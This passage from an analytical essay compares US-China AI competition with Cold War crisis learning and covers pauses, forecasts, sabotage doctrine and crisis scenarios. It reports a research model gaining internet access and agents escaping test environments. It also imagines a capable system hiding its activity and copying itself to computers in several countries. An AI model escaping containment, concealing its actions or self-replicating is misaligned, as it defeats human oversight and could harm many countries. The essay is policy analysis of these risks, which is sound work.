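On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, Axios reported. It later stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI set out what it had changed. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to wider use inside the company, and again before release.

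This is the best evidence of learning in any of the three cases, because OpenAI changed its procedures and gave up some training time. It is simple learning, since the company still plans to build more capable models. No rival laboratory in either country appears to have paused training in response, and neither government required one to.

The pauses were also nearly invisible to outsiders. Anyone with a Geiger counter could check the *Lucky Dragon* for radiation, but Chinese officials had to rely on OpenAI's account of what had happened and what it had fixed.

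American voters worry about AI even though it has caused no incident comparable to the *Lucky Dragon*. Ferguson cites polls in which two-thirds of Americans were concerned about AI's rapid development and 76 per cent wanted regulation. He says society is reacting before it has really felt the effects: "This may be paranoia. It may be prescience." Much of the opposition is about jobs, children or the electricity that data centres use. It could still push Washington towards regulation, as the campaign against fallout pushed governments towards a test ban, but the resulting rules might address something other than the danger that Amodei described.

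### A party journal and a president

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. The author writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The author adds that during an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI itself, models might develop goals people do not expect and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also warns that errors by military algorithms could quickly escalate a conflict, and that existing assessment methods cannot predict what advanced agents will be able to do.

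According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post also cautions that some readers take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and that the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The essay does not call for slowing down.

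The essay also devotes only one sentence to human survival, and much more space to poorer countries' lack of access to AI and to unnamed countries that impose export controls. Its proposed first steps for cooperation are weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, which are useful but have little to do with models escaping control. Xi struck a similar balance in July, when he said that AI should be like a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. In explaining the speech, Xinhua warned about horses without reins.

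Malenkov's sentence of 1954 was also an authoritative communist warning about the end of civilisation, and his colleagues made him take it back. *Qiushi*'s editors have so far kept the essay's warning, and on 27 November the journal's website reissued the part that contains it. This suggests that the warning was not a slip, but it does not show that anyone in the Chinese leadership has changed an order because of it.

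Trump has spoken more about a different danger, losing the AI race. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he said "Whoever wins AI wins" in Ireland on 13 September and argued that winning would itself help with the risks. *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026) quotes a post from the next day, in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that China would gain most from a slowdown. By November he was promising joint guardrails with Xi and saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super". He may have been changing his mind, or just speaking to a different audience.

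Taken literally, their words show the *Qiushi* author fearing what AI might do to everyone and Trump fearing what a Chinese victory would do to the United States. But their governments behave more alike than that, since both are still trying to build more capable AI. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. However, the post on *Qiushi* reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Its author's impression is that Chinese firms now take human-level AI seriously but do not expect something far beyond it. If that is right, these firms may be helping to create a danger that most of them do not think is real.

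Each government has also treated warnings from the other country, or from its own critics, as a way of helping the other side win. This suspicion hinders shared learning more than ignorance does, because new evidence does not easily remove it.

### Would one narrow danger be enough?

Perhaps the two governments do not need to agree about superintelligence. They already say that people, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and both militaries know how much damage a mistake could do. Because the danger of nuclear weapons is already clear, people can see why an AI system should not be able to launch a missile, even if they disagree about whether it has goals of its own.

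Cold War history partly supports this reply. Washington and Moscow learned at different speeds about different problems, and their most durable agreements, such as the one on incidents at sea, were narrow. An agreement on nuclear command would also give officers from both countries a reason to meet and something specific to discuss.

Even this danger is less clear than it sounds. Herbert Lin of Stanford, cited in the Modern War Institute essay, points out that promises to keep humans "in the loop" often leave open whether they cover the early-warning information a human would use to decide. The American nuclear command system has more than 250 separate parts, automated to varying degrees, and in 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that AI would help to "accelerate human decision-making". In June 1980 people made every decision, but false computer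 data still sent bomber crews running to their aircraft. A useful agreement would therefore have to cover warning systems, which both governments keep very secret.

An agreement on nuclear command would also leave most AI dangers unaddressed. Mythos had nothing to do with nuclear command, and neither did the agents that left their test environments. The test ban of 1963 had a similar limit. It dealt with fallout, which scientists could find in children's teeth, and the two governments could sign it without having settled whether a nuclear war could be won. Once the explosions were underground, the protests faded, and both countries went on to test more weapons there than they had in the open air. An agreement on nuclear command might likewise deal with the AI danger that generals already recognise, and make it easier to forget the training runs that nobody outside the companies can see.

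## How much time AI progress leaves

The United States and the Soviet Union had thirteen years between the first Soviet bomb and the Cuban missile crisis, the crisis that changed them most. Nobody knows whether the United States and China will have as long with AI. The table lists the main Cold War intervals and how long each would have lasted if events had moved ten times faster.

| Interval | Actual length | At ten times the speed |
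|---|---|---|
| First Soviet test to the Cuban missile crisis | 13 years | 16 months |
| Cuba to the hotline agreement | 8 months | 3½ weeks |
| Cuba to the first limits on long-range missiles | almost 10 years | just under a year |
| Cuba to the risk reduction centres | 25 years | 2½ years |

### The wait for a fright

Washington and Moscow went thirteen years without a direct line, then agreed to set one up within eight months of the Cuban crisis. The Americans made the decisive proposal six weeks after the crisis. Both governments acted quickly once they were frightened, so most of the delay came from the lack of an event frightening enough to make them act.

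This pattern depends heavily on one agreement, the direct line, which was easy to reach. Both governments had suggested it before the crisis, and it didn't require either to give up any weapons. With no comparable fright to hurry them, they took more than four years to sign an agreement on incidents at sea after the Americans first proposed one. The risk reduction centres came almost four years after Able Archer, which had frightened few people at the time. Ferguson argues that the Soviets did not feel ready to discuss missile limits until their strategic forces had caught up with America's.

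In the thirteen years before the Cuban missile crisis, engineers built the hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles that made it so frightening. If AI moves faster than nuclear weapons did, a comparably frightening crisis will probably come sooner too. How much governments can do in the months after it is a harder problem.

### A Cold War at ten times the speed

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the history of the atomic bomb if strategically important change had come ten times faster. The Manhattan Project would have taken three months, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. At that speed, the six days his advisers spent arguing in secret over an air strike and a blockade would have shrunk to about 14 hours. Robert Kennedy thought that if they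 had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about technology speeding up while people do not. If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. They compare the mismatch to living through the last century's inventions with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

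If negotiators still needed eight months to agree on a hotline, but weapons changed ten times faster, the arsenals would change as much during the talks as they did between October 1962 and the middle of 1969. By then the two sides were mutually vulnerable, which they had not been when the talks began. A four-year presidential term would contain as much change as the forty years from the first Soviet bomb to the fall of the Berlin Wall. Training staff would take even longer than the talks, if Krepon is right that new ideas in arms control mostly arrived with new people.

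A milder version of this has already happened. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risk in May 2024, and in September 2026 their governments agreed on the AI incident channel, which has no known staff. Over roughly the same period, the tasks AI models could handle became about 240 times as long. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, could handle tasks that take at least 16 hours. Success on these test tasks is a poor measure of strategic importance.

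### How fast is AI moving?

The factor of ten is only an illustration, and forecasters disagree about how much time is left by a decade or more.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They note that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of mental work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human amount. AI's share is small at first, so this hardly affects the total, but once it rivals the human share, total research effort begins to grow at something like AI's rate. They expect the biggest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where researchers need slow or expensive experiments. Their forecast assumes that developers do not agree to slow down.

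The argument depends on AI doing research, and there is now some evidence that it does. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee its agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Campbell (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. But the 26 per cent figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

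In November, after 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, the outside evaluator METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions make the result hard to check, but METR had no obvious wish to find it, and its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI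 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

There are two reasons to interpret the doubling cautiously. First, progress speeds up by less than researchers do, because they still have to wait for computing power and for each other. Staff would have to work about five times faster to double the pace of overall progress, according to a guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Second, progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration of about 90 per cent to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Still, METR found nothing that would obviously stop the acceleration over the next year.

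Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures and projects that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projection extends a short trend from one company a long way.

Forecasts of when AI will overtake people also vary widely. Researchers in the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite gave AI an even chance of being able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues add that forecast timelines have shortened quickly in recent years, and that many people now expect AI to match the most competent humans at most mental tasks within a decade.

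If AI reached this level in 2040, Washington and Beijing would have about thirteen years, as long as passed between the first Soviet nuclear test and the Cuban missile crisis. If it did so in 2030, they would have three or four, with one American presidential election in between. The two governments may not learn until late which date is closer to the truth, because the relevant abilities are "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

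### From better models to military power

A better AI model does not immediately change what an army can do. Citing the political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre, Rendall and colleagues argue that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, and that organisations then have to learn to use them. Fearon also doubts that superintelligence could easily find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, because the rival would take countermeasures.

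The American war with Iran in 2026 gives this argument some support, because AI could speed up the choice of targets much more easily than the manufacture of missiles. The Pentagon said it had struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, with the help of a data system that included Anthropic's Claude. But Ferguson, who thinks press reports exaggerated AI's role in the campaign, observes that the Americans used up munitions that will take many months to replace. They also had no good response when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones.

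Some military uses could still come early. The first atomic bomb came six years before the first nuclear power station, and governments that fear each other will often pay to get military technology sooner. Cyberattacks also need much less manufacturing than physical weapons. Mythos found thousands of software flaws without anyone building a new weapon, and an attacker with a similar model could start using it immediately. Defence would be slower because someone has to repair every vulnerable system.

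So Fearon and Scharre are probably right about ships, missiles and submarines, but much less so about computer networks. A government could face a sudden danger to its power grid even though the balance of forces has hardly changed. It could also overestimate what its rival's new model can do and react long before the model has any military effect.

### 1949 or 1962?

Ferguson compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. When he wrote in June 2026, the Americans had Mythos and China did not. Anthropic had called on Washington to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Ferguson thinks China's leaders have good reason to be afraid, and that Xi may act before the gap grows. The obvious target is Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might simply claim the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and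 challenge Washington to resist.

The same paper also puts the two countries close to another 1962, which Ferguson calls the "Taiwan Semiconductor Crisis". The comparisons to 1949 and 1962 seem to contradict each other, since the Soviets had barely begun to build an arsenal in 1949 and could have destroyed American cities by 1962. They are easier to reconcile if the AI rivalry is moving faster than the nuclear one did. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, whereas Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to eighteen months. At that rate, about three to eight times the Cold War pace, the thirteen years from the first Soviet bomb to the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to between twenty months and five years.

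This calculation is crude, and a lead in AI may not end as clearly as the American nuclear monopoly, which ended when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. By the time Chinese companies match Mythos, American companies will probably have something better, so China could match one model after another and still be behind. China also already has nuclear missiles that can reach the United States, which Stalin did not have in 1949.

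### Does learning need mutual vulnerability?

The AI rivals' place on the Cold War timeline matters most if rivals learn only once each can destroy the other, as Boudreaux and colleagues argued of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the same is true of AI, and the rivals are where Washington and Moscow were in 1946, much of the learning cannot begin until China catches up. Until then, the stronger side sees little reason to accept limits, and the weaker side suspects that any limit is meant to keep it weak. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946 because of that suspicion.

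But the hotline and the test ban do not fit a strict version of this rule. In 1963 the United States was still far ahead, and the two countries were not yet as vulnerable to each other as they would be later in the decade. The risk that a war might destroy several American cities and the whole Soviet Union was enough to bring them to agreement. Limits on weapons came only when the forces were closer to equal. Governments seem to need much less equality to agree on how to talk in a crisis than to agree on how many weapons each may build.

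Ferguson thinks the United States and China should start discussing limits before they are equal in AI, and move directly to détente. He wants this to be based on arms control for AI and a non-proliferation system for models as capable as Mythos. He argues that the Soviets could wait until they had caught up because Truman was restrained during the American nuclear monopoly. China, in his view, needs an agreement because it is behind and cannot count on the same restraint. He thinks the United States needs one too, because it now spends more on interest than on defence and cannot afford an uncontrolled arms race.

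The American half of this argument is easier to accept than the Chinese half. A weak government may want protection, but it can also seek it through secrecy and faster development, as Stalin did. Beijing would see that a non-proliferation system started now would preserve the American lead. Since Ferguson wrote, China has agreed to the incident channel, which limits nothing, but not to any limits on its models, a position that resembles Moscow's in 1963.

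Both governments are already vulnerable in another way, whatever the size of the American lead. An AI system that escaped human control could harm the country that built it as well as the rival. This danger would be a good basis for shared learning if both governments believed in it, but the disputes over AI risk in 2026 suggest that they do not yet believe in it strongly enough to change course.

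### The case that there is enough time

Slow adoption of AI is the best reason to think that rivals have time, at least outside cyberspace. A second reason is that communication is much faster than in 1962. But faster equipment would not have helped Washington reach Beijing in 1999, 2001 and 2023, when Chinese officials would not talk.

AI might also help governments think. Rendall and colleagues suggest that very capable AI could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone than people to the emotions and mental limits that cause misjudgments. In 1983 such a system might have told Perroots within minutes how unusual the Soviet alert was. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI advisers could help significantly, but expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain the bottleneck. The advice could also be wrong. Kenneth Payne, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks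 an AI built to assume a rational opponent might have made mistakes in the Cuban crisis that the officials avoided. The chatbot report on the Chinese ship nearly caused a boarding because people acted on it quickly. If each government consults its own AI, the governments may reach different conclusions faster.

The rivals also have institutions to build on. Nine months after their 1998 nuclear tests, India and Pakistan promised the kind of safeguards that Washington and Moscow had taken decades to work out. The United States and China already have hotlines and rules for meetings at sea, and they could adapt the US-Soviet missile-launch notices of 1988 to large training runs with few changes. But Kargil showed that copying an agreement is much quicker than acquiring the habits behind it. Rendall and colleagues add that AI more advanced than people still has no procedures comparable to those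 the superpowers developed over decades.

These arguments suggest that thirteen years would be ample time for the simpler agreements and that three or four might be enough. They give much less reason for optimism about agreements that need trust, new staff or a change of leader, since better AI models will not, for example, bring forward the 2028 American presidential election.

Developers could also give governments more time by slowing down. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible basis for such limits is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures,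 but warned that using loss this way has drawbacks. Loss does not cover the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could stay within the limit and still become far more capable. And if only American laboratories observed the limit, Washington would have to accept a smaller lead over China, which Trump has so far refused to do.

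## Which AI crises could be survived

Two rivals can learn from a crisis only if it frightens their leaders and leaves both sides able to act on the lesson. The Cuban missile crisis did both. Kennedy and Khrushchev saw the danger, knew whose missiles they were arguing about and could still withdraw them. They were also both still in office when their governments signed the hotline agreement. The two sides learned less from other dangerous moments because one side knew nothing about them, as with the nuclear torpedo aboard the Soviet submarine B-59.

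The table applies these tests to four kinds of AI crisis between the United States and China. The answers are rough judgements because none of the four has yet happened on a large scale.

| Crisis | Noticed? | Correctly attributed? | Reversible? | Frightening? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattack misread as a state attack | Usually | Slowly, perhaps wrongly at first | Mostly, if nobody retaliates | Only if it hits something vital |
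| Sabotage of a rival's AI project | Perhaps not | Doubtful if covert | Usually, if nobody dies | Mainly to the few who know |
| Confrontation over Taiwan | At once | Yes | Until the shooting starts | Very |
| Loss of control of a very capable system | Perhaps late | Disputed | Possibly not | Perhaps too late |

### A cyberattack that looks like an act of war

Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI agent to shut down part of the American power grid, and the agent's methods resemble those of Chinese state hackers. The power company would notice at once, but investigators might need weeks to work out who was responsible. The president would face demands for retaliation within hours. An agent that had escaped from a company's test, as some did in 2026, could cause the same confusion even though nobody had planned an attack.

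Blaming the wrong party for a cyberattack could be very dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that American generals have indicated they would answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. The paper cites this as a vague threat that works, since no rival has taken down the grid. But the threat cannot deter a runaway agent, and a criminal's attack could start a war between governments if a government were blamed for it. Rendall and colleagues write that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems, so both could expect to win.

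Leaders may also have less time to think. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, note that no Cold War proxy conflict became a war between the superpowers, which they attribute to crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded. It relied partly on leaders having hours to decide, and on enough distance between a superpower and its allies for one to restrain or disown the other. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to reduce both the time and the distance, though they allow that it could improve crisis management.

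Even so, a misread cyberattack is probably the most survivable of the four crises. Engineers can often restore what an intruder has shut down, and investigators may be able to use surviving computer logs to correct a false accusation. If the two governments compared evidence over the incident channel, they might agree on what went wrong. But a short blackout could anger the American public without frightening its leaders, and Washington might learn only that it should retaliate faster.

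### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some American writers want to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond with preventive sabotage to any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. Their reasoning, as Hendrycks and Khoja restate it, has four steps:

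1. A country with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces.
2. No rival could trust a promise not to use such weapons.
3. AI projects are easy to damage. The largest data centres are hard to put underground, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply of the best chips is fragile.
4. Rivals will therefore sabotage a project that seems close to dominance, and each government will hold back because it expects this.

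The sabotage would start with covert interference in a model's training. If that failed, a government could move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The proposal also includes talks about which projects would provoke an attack, and inspections to check what each side is doing.

Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to act first. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when each side was safer because a first strike could not succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is uncomfortable because the United States was at war with Iran the following year, and Iran, unlike China, had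 no nuclear weapons to respond with.

Several critics doubt that sabotage would stop a determined government. David Abecassis makes this case in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Developers can go back to a version of the model saved before the sabotage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a government loses about as much by abandoning a project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on.

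Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help without stopping a project altogether. A government that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a reasonable account of the burdens MAIM would impose. But if sabotage only delays a project, a frightened government will want to threaten something more valuable, and Abecassis thinks this would make escalation much more likely.

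The saboteur also has to know when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American intelligence seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and mistaking this for a race to superintelligence. It could just as plausibly miss a real breakthrough. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. If each government fears that the other will attack on bad information, each has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. They are right that the intelligence would be poor without MAIM too, but a policy of preventive sabotage gives officials a plan for acting on it.

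The main red line in the proposal is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Anthropic's estimates of Claude's share of its research suggest that companies are approaching this gradually, and it is hard to say what share should trigger an attack by Beijing. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that an unclear threshold can still deter, that talks can clarify it, and that most projections leave months or years between recursion and superintelligence. Inspections would also help, but Abecassis finds this part of the argument circular, because rivals would accept inspectors only under a threat of sabotage, and nobody can make that threat convincingly without first knowing what the rival is doing.

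### Small lessons or a large war?

Supporters of MAIM hope that small clashes would prevent a large one. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if talks fail, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, which reviews the arguments on both sides, includes a similar argument that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, leaving time to negotiate.

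Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM works whether or not anyone can tell who carried out the sabotage. That may be true of deterrence, but a government cannot learn to respect its rival's fears from a failure it blames on its own engineers. Covert sabotage would be fairly survivable, but it would therefore teach very little. To be understood, the saboteur would have to do something obvious, such as wrecking a data centre, and the victim would then have to decide how to answer an attack on its own territory. By contrast, Brezhnev could ignore an American alert in 1973 because it had damaged nothing.

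Some acts of sabotage might be obvious enough for rivals to learn from and mild enough for the victim to forgive. This might be true of a brief disruption of a training run, if the saboteur openly acknowledged it and then offered talks. But the saboteur would have to predict the victim's reaction correctly, and players in Schelling's games constantly misread signals that the other team had designed with care.

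Delaney estimates about a 25 per cent chance that such threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months. This figure is the product of three guesses: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then attack American AI projects effectively, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. Delaney also considers a case in which the attacks lead to nuclear war.

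Mazarr repeats a warning from his earlier paper with Rehman and Mueller that MAIM could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He recommends that both governments make their AI projects harder to cripple and promise not to attack each other's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, based on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. This seems the better approach, because a government that expects to survive sabotage can risk waiting for evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja fairly object, though, that if both sides protect their projects by hiding them, each may panic about what it can't see.

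### Taiwan and its chip factories

A confrontation over Taiwan would most resemble the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Ferguson thinks China might win control of the island's chip factories without an invasion by claiming the right to collect customs duties there. Everyone would notice such a claim, and nobody would doubt who was responsible. Beijing would leave Washington to decide whether to escalate, much as Kennedy's blockade left that decision to Khrushchev.

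At that stage both governments could still retreat. China could suspend its inspections, for example, while the United States accepted some face-saving paperwork. Once missiles had hit the factories, rebuilding them would take years. Americans and Taiwanese have threatened to destroy the factories if China seizes them, but Ferguson thinks this threat is no longer credible because the factories supply America's advantage in computing power. Anthropic projects that this advantage could reach about eleven to one if Washington tightens its chip controls. If Ferguson is right, both sides want the factories intact and have a good reason not to shoot near them, but each may also conclude that the other will give way first.

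Ferguson believes this crisis is closer than most experts assume, but six months after he wrote, Xi had made no such move and had met Trump twice more. Others see less urgency in Beijing. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts treat AI as a gradual competition. Karl Mueller, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that China might be content to let the Americans be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Beijing may expect to put the technology to better use.

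A Taiwan crisis would certainly frighten both governments, but it might not stay limited. Delaney points out that once fighting had begun over the island, attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish. Judging by past crises, Chinese officials would also refuse to talk in the first hours. Even if both governments backed down in time, they might learn more about chips than about managing crises. Officials in Washington and Beijing could use the Taiwan crisis to justify building more chip factories, as Soviet officials used the Cuban missile crisis to justify building more missiles.

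### Losing control of a system

Kempkey and colleagues identify problems of observability, attribution and intervention in a loss of control. A company can deal with all three fairly easily when a weak system escapes. A very capable system might hide what it was doing, and its operators could mistake the first signs for a software fault or a foreign intrusion. If it had copied itself to computers in several countries, their governments would have to cooperate within days to shut it down.

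A limited loss of control might still be the most instructive crisis. The country that built the system would suffer along with everyone else, so its rival would have less reason to suspect an attack. Outside investigators could also examine the evidence, as Japanese scientists did after Castle Bravo. The system would have to be capable enough to frighten both governments but weak enough for people to stop. Nobody knows how wide the gap between those levels is, or whether developers would notice that they had crossed it.

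### The chance of surviving several crises

The United States and China may face more than one AI crisis. If each crisis has the same chance *p* of ending in a catastrophe after which they can no longer learn, given that they survived the earlier ones, their chance of surviving *n* crises is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table shows the result for five crises when the risk starts at 20 per cent. The inputs are invented, and the results are not forecasts.

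| Effect of each crisis on the next | Risk in each crisis, per cent | Chance of surviving all five |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 33 per cent |
| Cuts the risk by a fifth | 20, 16, 12.8, 10.2, 8.2 | 48 per cent |
| Halves the risk | 20, 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 66 per cent |

In the best case, learning doubles the rivals' chance of survival but still leaves them with about a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. Most of that risk comes from the first crisis, which they face before they have learned anything. If each crisis instead carried a 5 per cent risk and they learned nothing, they would have a 77 per cent chance of surviving all five. On these numbers, milder crises improve the odds of survival more than learning quickly from severe ones does.

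AI progress could also offset what governments learn. If more powerful systems raised the risk by a quarter between one crisis and the next, the increase would exactly cancel a lesson that cut it by a fifth. The chance of survival would fall back to 33 per cent, even though both governments had learned from every crisis.

Kempkey and colleagues use a similar multiplication to study how small wars might draw in great powers, but warn that they judge only the direction of each effect, not its size. They do not apply this method to loss of control because they think the numbers would give false precision.

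### No second try, or many small failures?

Pessimists think the first serious crisis could be the last. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race to AGI with a nuclear standoff in a formal model. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy, and failure leads to a war with losses *D*. Leaving out a fixed cost, the strike looks worthwhile only if the prize is larger than *D* × (1 − π) / π. The prize must therefore exceed the losses from war if the chance of success is 50 per cent, and nine times those losses if it is 10 per cent. Waiting is safer when a rival can reliably strike back.

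In the model's AGI race, waiting offers no such safety. The country that finishes second gets almost nothing, and if the leader loses control of its system, both countries suffer the full damage. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the result a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first.

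The conclusion depends on the winner taking everything. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead, since their AI capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. James Fearon argues in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection that even then, a country with a well-organised nuclear force could answer coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war, so the United States could not simply use AGI to dictate to China. According to a RAND report, the loser of the sprint might also pull ahead later if it coped better with the disruption from AI.

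These are good reasons to think a country could recover from losing the AI race, provided its leaders believe it can and don't attack out of fear. They are much less reassuring about losing control of an AI system, because a nuclear arsenal that deters governments might not deter an AI.

Mazarr expects many smaller failures instead. He thinks superintelligence will emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and arrive in some fields long before others, so neither side will win at a single moment. He also expects AI to cause a long series of separate dangers, such as an engineered pathogen, an attack on critical infrastructure or a system that escapes control. The escapes and software flaws of 2026 fit his prediction fairly well. But people learned from them how to contain the systems of 2026, and a much more capable system could fail in ways that those fixes do not cover. Gradual progress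 makes early warnings likely, but it does not guarantee that the last one will come early enough to prevent a disaster.

### Kreps's case for speed

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same collection that the real danger is the long, uncertain period before AGI. While rivals cannot tell how far ahead the other is or what it intends, she argues, each will assume the worst. She cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty led to repeated crises. Most writers want AI to slow down so that governments can adapt, but Kreps argues that rivals would spend less time guessing if AI advanced faster and they could watch it happen.

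Kreps also thinks AGI could calm crises. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and could follow common rules for testing these simulations without sharing their models. If both sides got similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other. Kreps acknowledges that the systems could make the same errors, and that a government that reveals its progress may lose out to one that keeps its progress secret.

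Clarity about who was ahead did not always reduce tensions in the Cold War, however. In October 1961 Gilpatric removed much of the uncertainty by announcing how far ahead American nuclear forces were, and a year later Khrushchev had missiles in Cuba. A Chinese leader who learned exactly how far behind China was in AI might feel no safer than Khrushchev did.

Miles Brundage, another contributor, argues that speed itself is the danger because it makes companies careless. Outside testers once had months with some new models, but by 2025 they often had days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so "faster" in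 her argument could still mean a decade or more.

Her case depends much more on openness than on speed. She assumes that each government can see the other's test results and roughly how much computing power it is using. Rivals that shared this information while developing AI slowly would have longer to act on it. Fast, secret development would expose them to the surprises Kreps fears and leave them less time to recover from each.

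## Learning without living through a crisis

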